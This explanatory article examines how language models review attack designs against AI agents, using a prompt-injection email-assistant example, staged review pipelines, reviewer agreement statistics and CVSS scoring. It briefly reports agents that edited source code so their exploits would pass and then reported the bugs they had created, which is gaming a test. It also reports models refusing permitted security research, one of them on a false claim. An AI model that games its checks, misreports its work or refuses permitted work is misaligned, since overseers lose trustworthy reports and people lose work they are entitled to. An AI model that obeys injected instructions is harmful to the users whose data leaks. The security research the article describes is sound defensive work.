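# Using language models to review attack designs against AI agents, and how reliable their threat assessments are

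## What does it mean to have language models review an attack on an AI agent?

Language-model review of attack designs is an AI security practice in which a researcher or security team gives one or more language models a written plan for an attack on an AI agent and asks whether the attack would work and how much harm it would do. The plan, called the attack design, may be untested. A model that criticises the plan is called a reviewer model. Several models reviewing the same plan form a review panel, whether they come from different developers or are copies of one model. Some teams stop after one round, while others revise the design or the verdict and submit it for further rounds.

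An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code shell. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines it more fully as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state over many turns, plans towards a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. If an attacker misleads a chatbot, the damage usually stops at a bad answer unless a person acts on it, but an agent can carry the error further. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, describe how a misleading input alters an agent's decision, the decision leads to a tool call, the tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent later reads that changed state as new input.

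Many attacks on agents use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will act for the attacker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the three parties in a typical case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of that source and need not be present when the agent reads it.

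### The email assistant

Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's email. An outsider sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction to forward private mail to the outsider's address. When the user later asks for a summary of recent messages, the assistant retrieves the outsider's message along with the rest. If the assistant treats the hidden instruction as part of the user's request, it forwards the private mail, even though the user has done nothing unusual.

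Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) opened a public contest on almost this scenario, in which entrants sent messages to a simulated email client to try to trigger a specified tool call. The results paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), attributes such attacks to language models' limited ability to tell instructions from data. A later benchmark, *LivePI* (2026), includes a task even closer to the example, with an injected instruction to summarise recent inbox messages and forward the summary to an outside address.

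An attack design for this case has to describe the agent and its situation as well as the instruction hidden in the email. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) proposes a format, the threat snapshot, that records what the agent is and can do, what state it is in when the attack arrives, what the attacker wants, and how the attack reaches the agent. Here, the agent is an assistant with permission to read and send email, and the attack arrives while it is summarising the inbox. The attacker wants private mail sent to an outside address and delivers the attack in an ordinary incoming message. If the design omits the permission to send, a reviewer cannot know whether the attack is easy or impossible.

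### Inventing, judging and reviewing

Security teams use language models for three jobs related to attacks, and people can easily mistake a model's skill at one for skill at another.

A model can invent attacks, and an agent built on one can also run them. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode to which a single operator gave goals in plain language. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a mid-sized Meta model. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal, was 85%. Kimi 2.5 was both the attacker and the scorer, and nobody has formally compared the agent with expert human operators.

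Scoring is a separate job, in which a judge model reads the record of an attack already run and decides whether it succeeded or how severe the outcome was. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) gave three judge models the logs of 188 runs of agents with email, calendar and file tools, and asked them to rate severity from 0 to 6. Their ratings exactly matched those of a rule-based scorer in 86% to 97% of runs, depending on the judge. This agreement is good, but each log listed the tools the agent had called and whether each call went through.

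A judge can read in the email assistant's log that a message went to an outside address, but a reviewer model has no log and has to predict whether one would. Prediction is harder, and the judges' scores are not evidence that models can do it. The distinction between judging and reviewing is not always clear. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), one model proposes a rule for deciding whether an attack on an agent has succeeded, and another criticises it, over several rounds. This resembles a design review, except that the models revise the scoring rule rather than the attack.

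### What a threat assessment has to answer

A threat assessment covers at least four questions. The first is whether the attack is feasible, meaning that some path leads from the incoming message to an outgoing one. There may be no such path if the assistant cannot send anything without the owner's click. The second is how likely the attack is, which includes both how often an attempt would succeed and how often anybody would make one. The third is severity, or how much harm the attack does if it succeeds. An attacker who gets the assistant to forward a medical file does far more harm than one who gets it to forward a lunch invitation, though both attacks succeed. The fourth is whether a given defence blocks the attack or only shifts it to another path.

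A reviewer can correctly identify a flaw but misjudge its severity. Anthropic reported on 1,752 software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms assessed nearly all of them. The assessors found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

Even a test that is actually run can overstate how well a defence works. When Owiredu-Ashley removed the email-sending tool from one agent, the benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 defended runs, the agent still reached the attacker's address by adding it to a calendar invitation. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it counted this run as a failed attack. A reviewer who assessed the design without running it, and considered only whether the email could be sent, would have approved the same defence.

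Likelihood estimates probably have the weakest support. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of risks to language-model applications, compiled for the security organisation OWASP, with a large collection of recorded incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data, with an uncertainty range from fourth to eighteenth. The experts may still be right, because incident records include only what somebody noticed and reported, and a leak through an email assistant may leave few signs.

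### Why teams ask models, and why more than one

The main reason to have language models review attacks is a shortage of expert time. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an article from the OpenSSL project, describes a rise in security reports and enquiries from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70. Engineers had to read a little over 400 reports in twelve months, of which 43 led to a published CVE, the public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) covers a survey by the security firm ProjectDiscovery, which found that nearly half of security teams in organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or postpone findings without fully verifying them, for lack of time.

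Models are cheap by comparison. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) ran a 31-day campaign in which some models reported possible software defects and others tried to refute the reports. Subscriptions cost about $250, not counting his own labour. The US cybersecurity agency CISA plans something similar on a larger scale, with an AI front end to sort hundreds of thousands of incoming cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. The official, Jay Gazlay, also said "I need to see proof" before deciding on a policy or telling anyone to act.

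AI review is supposed to reduce reviewers' workload, but AI tools also create much of that workload. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says that GitHub's security team receives theoretical attack scenarios that don't hold up under scrutiny, and that it now requires a working proof of concept with each submission. Attack designs against agents can create the same problem, because a model can write a hundred variants of the email attack in minutes, while running them properly requires a test copy of the assistant, harmless data and repeated attempts.

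Teams ask several models partly to guard against the blind spots of any one. Agarwal used a model from a second developer because same-family models, which share a lineage or much of their training, may repeat one another's mistakes. In one of his projects, the outside model found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the same-family reviewers had approved. Teams also use disagreement between models to choose which cases people should review. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), four models label each case twice, the second time after seeing one another's labels. Humans inspect only the cases where the models disagree or change their answers, which came to under 1.8% of the total. This greatly reduces human review, but it relies on the remaining labels being right, because nobody checks them.

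### What a verdict can be checked against

Testing how well a reviewer model performs requires comparing its verdicts with a reference standard. Three standards are in common use, and they measure different things.

Expert ratings are best suited to severity, because an experiment can't measure how much a leaked message matters. Experts usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. An assessor grades properties such as what access an attacker needs and how much data the flaw exposes, and a fixed formula turns the grades into a score and a level, from None to Critical. A CVSS score therefore combines the harm a flaw can do with how easy it is to exploit, two things a threat assessment should keep separate. Expert ratings can also vary. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) looks closely at four vulnerability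 reports that each had two published severity labels, and the labels disagreed on three of them. An expert who rates an attack design without testing it is also making a prediction, as the model is.

Checking an attack's feasibility calls for running it, or a safe version of it. Agarwal reports that ten dedicated reviewer agents unanimously confirmed a flaw in the OpenSSL cryptography library, which a single test then showed did not exist. Tests of attacks on agents are less conclusive, because each result holds for one model, one set of defences and one wording of the hidden instruction. If the email assistant ignores the instruction once, another wording may still work. Tests can also be faulty. One of Agarwal's demonstrations appeared to confirm a leak but had detected its own calculation.

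The third standard is the maintainer's decision, meaning whether the people responsible for a system accept the report and change something. This shows whether they think the problem deserves a fix, which depends on their workload and priorities as well as the facts. The security firm VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's figure of 91.4% for findings that were real, because Anthropic's public ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. The doubt is reasonable, but a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first. The lack of a visible fix is just as hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports that only about 6% of the vulnerabilities from the same programme had one after roughly nine weeks. For an email assistant, it may be unclear whether the maintainer is the company that built the assistant or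 the developer of the model inside it.

None of these standards says how often real attackers would try the attack.

### Agreement beyond chance

Comparisons between models and experts are often reported as percentage agreement, which can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose experts and a model each sort 100 attack designs into severe and not severe. The experts label 80 severe, the model labels 90 severe, and their labels match on 80 designs. If the model had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, both would be expected to label 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of designs severe and 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% not severe, for a total of 74% agreement by chance.

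Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) sets out the usual guidelines, under which values from 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate" and up to 0.8 "substantial". The raw counts show why 0.23 is a poor score. They imply that the model recognised only 5 of the 20 designs the experts thought minor. A model that called every design severe would also agree with the experts 80% of the time, and its kappa would be 0.

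For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Owiredu-Ashley's judges had weighted kappas of 0.88 to 0.97 against the rule-based scorer. The weighted kappa between the expert and incident rankings of AI risks was only 0.20, with an interval that includes zero.

Kappa measures agreement between two raters, so it can be high even when both are wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), which did not study attacks on AI agents, three models labelled students' errors in mathematics tutoring dialogues. The models agreed more with each other (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) than any of them did with the human consensus (0.52 to 0.60).

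### Direct evidence and analogy

A direct test of design review would have models judge attack designs against agents, then run the attacks or have experts rate the same designs. Little published work does this. *SkillVetBench* (2026) comes fairly close. It has a model review add-ons for agents for security risk and compares the model's grades with CVSS scores. Add-ons that expose data, the same kind of harm as in the email example, averaged only 1.84 on CVSS, but the model marked them as suspicious. The paper counts this as something the model adds to conventional scoring. That may be right, but the disagreement alone does not show which rating is correct.

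The other evidence is only analogous. Owiredu-Ashley's experiment concerns real attacks on agents, but the models graded finished runs. Agarwal's reviewers assessed claims on paper, but those claims were about software and technical standards. The difference between software and agents matters most for feasibility, because a flaw in a fixed version of a program is either there or not, while an agent may obey a hidden instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next.

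Studies of written risk ratings are even less like reviewing attack designs, and the models in them don't all err in the same direction. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) had five models and 50 human professionals rate the security of a fictional business partner from its answers to a questionnaire, and the models rated the risk lower than the professionals did. Feng and colleagues, using mostly older models on bug reports, found overestimates far more common than underestimates. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a model and workers rate the plausibility of written scenarios of workplace-agent risk. The model's average rating was 4.81 out of 5 and the workers' was 4.03, though the workers saw only 450 of the 8,356 scenarios. In *Toward Quantitative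 Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a panel of model-simulated experts gave estimates of cyber-attack risk with less spread than those of human experts, which could mean real agreement or just a lack of variety. Applying a correction factor from any one of these studies to attack designs would be unwise.

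## How is a staged review run, and what has one produced?

A staged review splits a threat assessment into separate jobs and gives them to different reviewers, so that each can catch the others' mistakes. Teams use different numbers of steps, but a full version includes a brief for the reviewers, independent first verdicts, an attempt at refutation, some reviewers with less context, a reviewer from another developer, an empirical check and a human decision. Almost all of this practice comes from reviewing software flaws, and nobody has published a standard procedure for attack designs against agents.

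### Setting up the review

The brief gives reviewers the attack design, a description of the agent, and the questions they have to answer. It should rule out designs that are too vague to be proved wrong. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a rule that a model must state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses before it can report a flaw. The rule got rid of empty findings, such as reports that someone with permission to write to a database can write to it. A design against the email assistant would be just as empty if it assumed the attacker already controlled the user's account.

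Models also look in the wrong place when details are missing. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) presents MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that look for software flaws and try to prove them. MDASH reproduced 88.45% of the 1,507 known flaws in a public benchmark. When Microsoft examined the failures, it found that 82% of the findings that targeted the wrong area of code came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no function or file.

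Asking one question at a time also seems to help. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of its early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that models reason better when "is this code buggy?" and "can an attacker reach the bug?" are asked separately. Cloudflare gives no figures for this, but the advice is easy to apply to attack designs. One can ask the model whether the email assistant would obey a hidden instruction and, separately, whether it can send mail without the user's click.

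Reviewers then give their first verdicts without seeing anyone else's, so that the first confident answer doesn't influence the rest. *The Star Chamber*, a code-review tool described on the blog of the software company Mozilla.ai, sends the same material to models from three developers in parallel and sorts the problems they raise by how many models raised them. Its developer found that problems raised by all three were almost always worth fixing, but that a remark from only one model was sometimes the most valuable. These are one user's impressions, not backed by a count, but they are a good reason not to settle a threat assessment by majority vote. One reviewer in three may notice a real problem that the other two missed, such as a way for the email assistant to leak data through a calendar invitation.

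### Trying to refute the design

Refutation needs its own reviewers because models agree too readily. Agarwal cites work by Jain and colleagues in which judge models accepted 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Cloudflare also found that a model asked to find bugs will report them whether or not the code has any, and that it hedges most of its reports with "possibly" or "in theory".

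Cloudflare uses a second agent, with a different prompt and a different model, whose only job is to disprove the first agent's findings. It cannot file new ones. The company says this works far better than telling one agent to be careful. In Microsoft's system, agents called debaters argue for and against the claim that an attacker could reach and exploit each flaw, and a finding gains credibility when a debater fails to refute it. That is reasonable when the debater is able to spot the mistake, but a failed refutation is very weak evidence if the debater shares the assumption that misled the first model.

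A reviewer who has read a persuasive case for an attack may also adopt its framing. Agarwal therefore gave some reviewers only the claim, without the supporting argument. He cites experiments by Song in which reviewers who started in a fresh session did better than those who continued in the session that produced the work.

More context can sometimes make a critic more useful, however. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), Kang, Rawls and colleagues ran attacks on agents in simulated workplaces. A critic explained each failure, and a separate attacker model used the explanation to write the next attempt. Eventually, 57.3% of attacks succeeded when the critic worked from a transferred account of the run, compared with 63.2% when the critic was the target agent's own session, which still held everything the agent had read and done. Removing the agent's reasoning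 from that session cut later success by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of attack.

These critics were explaining attacks that had already failed, whereas a reviewer of an untested design has no run to examine. But the two results are compatible if teams separate facts from advocacy. A reviewer of the email attack should be given exact information about which tools the assistant has and when it asks for confirmation, but doesn't need to see another model's praise for the attack.

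A reviewer from another developer is included to catch mistakes that models from the same family tend to share. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* is one of the few papers to measure what such a reviewer adds. In this 2026 paper, DeepSeek models examined code samples for flaws and a Qwen3 model checked their claims. The system raised false alarms on 119 of 130 harmless samples without the checker and on 78 with it. Precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, rose from 52.6% to 62.9%. These figures work out to about 132 real flaws reported in both conditions, so the checker removed false alarms with almost no loss of real flaws.

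That is a useful gain, but the system still raised a false alarm on 60% of the harmless samples. The comparison was also with having no checker, so it can't separate the benefit of using a different developer's model from the benefit of having any checker.

### Testing and deciding

A test can expose a factual error that every reviewer shares. Microsoft says that many suspected flaws in one Windows logging component looked interesting until somebody tried to build a file that would trigger them. For the email assistant, a safe version of the attack would send dummy messages to an address the team controls, and the team would have to run it many times.

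Models can also cheat on tests. Cloudflare caught agents editing a program's source code so that their exploit would work, then reporting the bug they had created. It now requires every test to run against the original code, and uses ordinary software to check that the files cited in a report exist. A similar mistake when testing an attack on an agent would be to run it on a test copy with the confirmation step switched off. The attack would succeed, but the team would learn nothing about the real assistant.

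The last step is a human decision. People can reopen a design that the models wrongly rejected, and they can weigh consequences that no test measures. How much they review varies a lot. Cloudflare requires a person to approve every change to its live systems. *The Star Chamber* leaves every choice to the developer. In the threat-intelligence study *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, people looked only at cases where the models disagreed or changed their labels.

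Refusals can disrupt any of these steps, because attack designs resemble requests that models learn to turn down. Agarwal counted 6 outright refusals in about 940 delegated tasks, all from the cheaper of two models from the same developer. Two were based on the false statement that certain vulnerability identifiers did not exist. Cloudflare found Mythos Preview inconsistent. It declined to research one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. When Kang and colleagues asked the target agent to write the next attack against itself, refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%, and attack success fell to 46.2%. Some of that drop occurred without refusals, because agents wrote weaker attacks than their own diagnosis called for. A review panel therefore has to count a refusal as a missing verdict and allow for the possibility that a reviewer gives a weaker answer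 than it could.

### Agarwal's 31-day campaign

The best-documented staged review is Agarwal's Refute-or-Promote. Over 31 days, he used it on seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Several "hunter" agents searched different parts of each target for candidate flaws, and each had to give reasons its own candidate might not be exploitable. An orchestrating agent then moved the candidates through four stages. Agarwal read the final reports and could overrule the agents.

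| Stage | Reviewers | Candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent arguing that the flaw is real, two arguing that it isn't | About 63% of all candidates |
| B | Two for and three against, with different amounts of context | About 42% of those left |
| C | An empirical test, then a challenge to the severity score | No separate figure |
| D | A model from another developer, with only a short summary | About 5 candidates |

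In all, the review rejected about 135 of about 171 suspected security flaws, or 79%. The figures for the individual stages are rough. If Stage A removed 63% and Stage B removed 42% of the remainder, about 37 candidates were left. About 36 survived the whole process, so the last two stages could have rejected only one or two, yet Agarwal attributes about five rejections to the outside model alone. He assigned the rejections to stages by himself afterward, and some projects sent several batches through the process, which probably explains the mismatch.

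The cleanest figures come from two later projects, the colour-management library lcms2 and the cryptography library wolfSSL. Agarwal had settled on a protocol by then, and it rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

A rejection rate depends heavily on the quality of the candidates under review, so a high rate does not by itself show that the review is accurate. Cloudflare's rejection rate at its first validation step fell from 40% to 11% after the company gave its flaw-hunting models better background information. The validators were probably seeing fewer bad candidates and had not necessarily become more lenient.

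Acceptance by outsiders is better evidence. Agarwal's campaign led to four CVEs, a defect report that the C++ committee accepted into its working draft, and eight merged security-related fixes without a CVE. A good number of the candidates that survived review were therefore real. Agarwal did not measure how many real flaws his process missed, so nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were also real. Cloudflare says it can't give a false-negative rate either, because no list of every real bug exists.

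Reviewers in Stage C were also told to challenge the CVSS severity scores, and they lowered them in 8 of 9 cases. Agarwal treats the changes as corrections, and the models that found the flaws may well have exaggerated their severity. But reviewers told to challenge a score will tend to lower it whether or not it was too high, so the reductions don't show that the new scores were more accurate.

The main evidence for using the outside model comes from libfuse, a library for building file systems. Anthropic's Claude agents had approved 19 proposed fixes there, and OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of them. Codex also found three bugs that the Claude agents had missed. Additional Claude agents did not catch these problems either, so it is less likely that just any extra reviewer would have caught them. But with only 19 fixes, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 40%.

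### Two unanimous mistakes

In the first OpenSSL campaign, the agents believed they had found a padding oracle, a leak that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered versions of it and comparing the program's reactions. In Agarwal's detailed account, ten dedicated reviewers, including one from a stronger class of model, confirmed the flaw and gave it a CVSS score of 5.9. He says in his summary that more than 80 agents endorsed it, but that was the size of the whole campaign.

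All of them had assumed that whenever a message passed a certain format check, the program would recover the real key. This is true of the original message. But an altered message that happens to pass produces a wrong key, which then fails a later check. From outside, the program's reaction looks the same as if the first check had failed, so the attacker learns nothing. A fresh copy of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, which showed that the supposed flaw did not exist.

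Agarwal made testing compulsory because of this failure, so it is evidence against review by argument alone more than against the finished protocol. That should worry anyone reviewing attacks on agents, because a panel that assesses an untested design has only argument to go on. If the developers built the email assistant not to treat retrieved messages as instructions, ten reviewers could just as easily assume that it does and agree that it will forward private mail.

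The opposite mistake happened with lcms2. Reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw and told Agarwal not to report it. They reasoned that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger it and had no plausible way to deliver one. Agarwal had the case reopened and asked an agent to look for other ways to trigger the flaw. It found one that needed a file of only 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw later received a CVE.

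The reviewers had judged only one version of the attack but dismissed the underlying weakness as well. This error is especially likely with attack designs against agents, because an attacker can reword a hidden instruction with almost no effort. A reviewer should have to specify whether it is claiming that this particular email would not fool the assistant or that no email would, which is a much stronger claim.

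Unanimity also makes mistakes harder for people to catch. A review that sends only disagreements to a human would have sent neither of these cases. Breaking the agreement doesn't always require a model from a different family. In the wolfSSL project, three agents misread the same passage of a specification in the same way, and a stronger model from the same family corrected them after starting without their reasoning. Agarwal concludes that unanimity alone should not raise confidence in either direction. Three or four incidents can't establish how often unanimous panels are wrong, but they show that a unanimous verdict still needs to be tested.

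### How far the campaign's evidence reaches

One experienced person ran the whole campaign, and nobody has repeated it independently. Agarwal never removed steps one at a time to see what changed, so the claim that each step catches its own kind of error is a hypothesis. He also kept changing the protocol. After OpenSSL he wrote 56 rules, each based on a particular failure or near miss, and carried about 30 of them over to wolfSSL. His growing experience may therefore explain the later success as much as the order of the stages does.

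The target mattered too. About 15 agents produced two CVEs on libfuse, while more than 80 produced none on Chrome, which may be a harder target.

The evidence also concerns software and technical standards rather than attack designs, and testing, the most dependable part of the method, is the hardest to transfer. Three test runs settled the OpenSSL case, but three failed attempts against the email assistant would not settle whether the attack works. The steps that take less work, such as withholding the advocate's argument or using a second developer's model, can be applied to attack designs unchanged, but Agarwal did not measure their separate effects.

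### Staged reviews of attacks on agents

Published reviews of attacks on agents usually cover only part of the process. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* studies attacks that enter an agent's context, memory or reusable skills during one user request and take effect during a later one. The paper uses a review loop to write the rules for deciding whether each attack has succeeded. Three models from different developers have fixed roles in the loop. Qwen3.5-Flash proposes a rule, which may specify the tool calls that must appear in the log and the address that must receive the data. DeepSeek-v3.2 checks it for missing steps, conditions loose enough to count failures as successes, and conditions strict enough to miss real successes. Gemini-3-Flash then approves the rule or rewrites it for another round. If it has not approved the rule after three rounds, the loop stops and keeps the latest version.

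Two people independently checked 100 of the resulting rules, and one judged 90 correct and the other 89. The paper gives more prominence to a figure of 97%, but that is how often the two annotators agreed with each other, not how often the rules were right. So about one rule in ten was still wrong after three models had worked on it, and each faulty rule can distort the attack success rate. The audit covered only the finished rules, so we don't know how much the loop improved on the first drafts, if at all. Reviews of attack designs could still copy the loop's requirement that the critic look for errors in both directions, since a reviewer told only to refute looks in just one.

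*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a review on paper. Its system reads an application's source code and writes attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps. A panel of models scores the results on 16 qualities, another model challenges the scores and can only lower them, and human experts adjudicate. The test covered seven cloud applications, one built on generative AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trees, threat descriptions and proposed defences scored between 0.63 and 0.68, but the matching of attack steps to known techniques scored only 0.29.

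The system does not carry out attacks, so these scores describe only how sound the plans looked. A verifier that can only lower scores sensibly guards against lenient judges, but it can't raise the score of a good plan that the panel has underrated, which was the error in the lcms2 case. *ThreatForest* found that a single request to the same model matched or beat its staged pipeline on the quality of individual trees and threat descriptions, and more than doubled the pipeline's score for matching techniques. The staged pipeline gave broader coverage in a more consistent format.

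*ASTRIDE* (2025) applies a similar idea directly to agents. Several models examine a diagram of an agent application and predict threats, including prompt injection. Another model then validates, reconciles and ranks their predictions in a single list. This list is convenient for a security team, but it can hide that only one model predicted a particular threat, so a team that works this way should also keep the separate predictions.

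*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest published case to a full staged review, a system that looks for weaknesses in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. One model must first state why the coding agent would fail, under what condition, and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. A second agent then writes an attack to test the explanation, the system runs it in an isolated environment, and a third agent compares the record with the original claim. Fixing the claim in advance prevents the models from inventing a reason for a successful attack afterwards.

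The system accepts an explanation only after at least three runs have confirmed it, including at least one in which the attack succeeded. It also requires

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive runs + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four conclusive runs give 4/6, or about 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 4/7, or about 0.57, so the explanation needs more evidence. This is a better standard for attacks on agents than a single demonstration, because an agent may behave differently from one run to the next.

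Every ten rounds, a critic with no memory of the earlier work examines the accumulated explanations for gaps, weak hypotheses and successes that merely exploit the scoring. When Mao and colleagues removed the critic, attack success during the search barely changed, falling from 74.00% to 72.46%, but success on a set of new cases, with one attempt at each, fell by 17.78 percentage points. The critic mainly helped the explanations work on new cases, a benefit that a team counting only successes during the search would have missed.

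This is the best evidence so far that a critic helps with work on agent attacks, but it doesn't show that a panel can judge a design before anyone tries it, because the critic read the results of attacks that had already run. The study also doesn't show what a model from another developer would have added as a reviewer, since Claude Opus 4.8 filled every role in one setup and GPT-5.5 filled every role in the other. The explanations did help with defence. When Mao and colleagues repaired the conditions that the explanations named, attack success on one benchmark fell by 41.11 points, and the repairs beat the strongest general-purpose defence by an average of 14.44 points.

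## How closely do models' severity ratings match those of security experts?

Severity is the easiest part of a threat assessment to compare with human judgement, because public databases hold CVSS scores for tens of thousands of software flaws. In the most detailed comparison, models that read full bug reports chose the right severity level at most half the time, and when they were wrong they usually rated the flaw too high. Nearly all of this evidence concerns software flaws. A few researchers have scored attacks on language models, but none of the studies below had models and experts independently rate the same attack designs against agents.

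### Scoring the email attack

An assessor using CVSS version 3.1 grades a flaw on eight metrics. Four describe how easy the attack is, and three describe the harm it does. The eighth, Scope, records whether the harm crosses from one security authority to another, for example from a program into a system that someone else controls. Together, the eight grades form the flaw's vector. The table gives one reasonable vector for the email assistant, using the weights that *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) lists for each grade.

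| Metric | Grade | Reason | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | The attacker only has to send an email | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity | Low | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required | None | The attacker needs no account on the system | 0.85 |
| User Interaction | Required | The user has to ask for a summary | 0.62 |
| Scope | Unchanged | The assistant and the mailbox serve the same user | Selects the formula |
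| Confidentiality | High | The attacker obtains private mail | 0.56 |
| Integrity | None | The attack alters no data | 0 |
| Availability | None | The assistant keeps working | 0 |

The first four weights multiply into an exploitability score:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.835

The last three combine into a single figure for harm:

harm = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

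With Scope unchanged, the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.595. The two scores add up to 6.430, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5. Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so this is a Medium attack.

Now suppose the assessor decides that the hijack does cross an authority boundary. CVSS then uses a different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08:

impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 3.993

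score = 1.08 × (2.835 + 3.993) ≈ 7.374, which rounds up to 7.4

That is High, although nothing about the attack has changed.

CVSS precedents support both answers on whether Scope changes. Feng and colleagues cite the specification's example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise every system file on the computer. Its Scope is unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same authority. The email assistant likewise has the user's permission to read and send mail. But Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* that Scope always counts as changed in stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants a script on a website and it later runs in a visitor's browser. A hidden instruction that sits in an inbox until the assistant reads it looks very similar to such a script.

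Other grades are open to argument too, and between them they can move the attack through three levels.

| Reading of the email attack | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 6.5 | Medium |
| The hijack crosses an authority boundary | 7.4 | High |
| The assistant summarises new mail without being asked | 7.5 | High |
| Both of these | 8.6 | High |
| Success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | 5.3 | Medium |
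| The same, and only a little private mail leaks | 3.1 | Low |

None of the eight CVSS metrics measures how often an attack works. If the assistant obeys the hidden instruction one time in ten, the assessor can only rate Attack Complexity as High, which is also the obvious rating for an attack that works one time in a thousand. A CVSS score therefore can't replace the feasibility part of a threat assessment.

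### Ratings of full bug reports

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng and colleagues) gathered 4,281 public reports from bug bounty platforms, where companies pay outside researchers to report flaws. It tested eight models on 240 of the reports, all from the platform Huntr. The reference standard was the CVSS vector that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on for each report. The study tested 30 combinations of model and prompt. The prompts asked the model to work step by step, included a worked example, did both, or did neither.

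GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model did best, with 49.58% of severity levels correct. Answering Medium every time would have scored 39.17%. A simple classifier trained on word and phrase counts from other reports scored 42.92%. The best language models were only slightly ahead of this classifier, and with only 240 reports, each percentage has a margin of error of about six points either way.

Changing the prompt had little effect on the large models' accuracy. GPT-4o scored between 44.58% and 49.58% across the prompts. Further training on about 4,000 reports raised the accuracy of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 56.25%. However, Feng and colleagues chose the training settings using results on the same 240 reports used to measure accuracy, and they call the figure an optimistic upper bound.

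Many of the errors were large. Depending on the combination, 5.0% to 41.6% of ratings were off by two or more levels, as when a model rates a Low flaw High. The models also tended to overrate severity. Every combination rated at least 45.4% of reports too high, and the worst did so for 91.0%. When the prompt contained just a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the benchmark's 25 Low reports.

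One combination, however, did not share the tendency to overrate. It scored 47.9% of reports too low and must also have scored at least 45.4% too high, so its errors were close to balanced.

The models ranked Low flaws among the High ones, so a security team that started at the top of the list would spend time on minor problems while serious ones waited. If the models had instead rated every flaw exactly one level too high, the team could still have worked through the list in the right order.

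### Why the ratings run high

Feng and colleagues then read the models' explanations for four of the reports and found three recurring confusions. Four reports are too few to show how common each confusion is, but the pattern of errors across the whole benchmark is consistent with these confusions.

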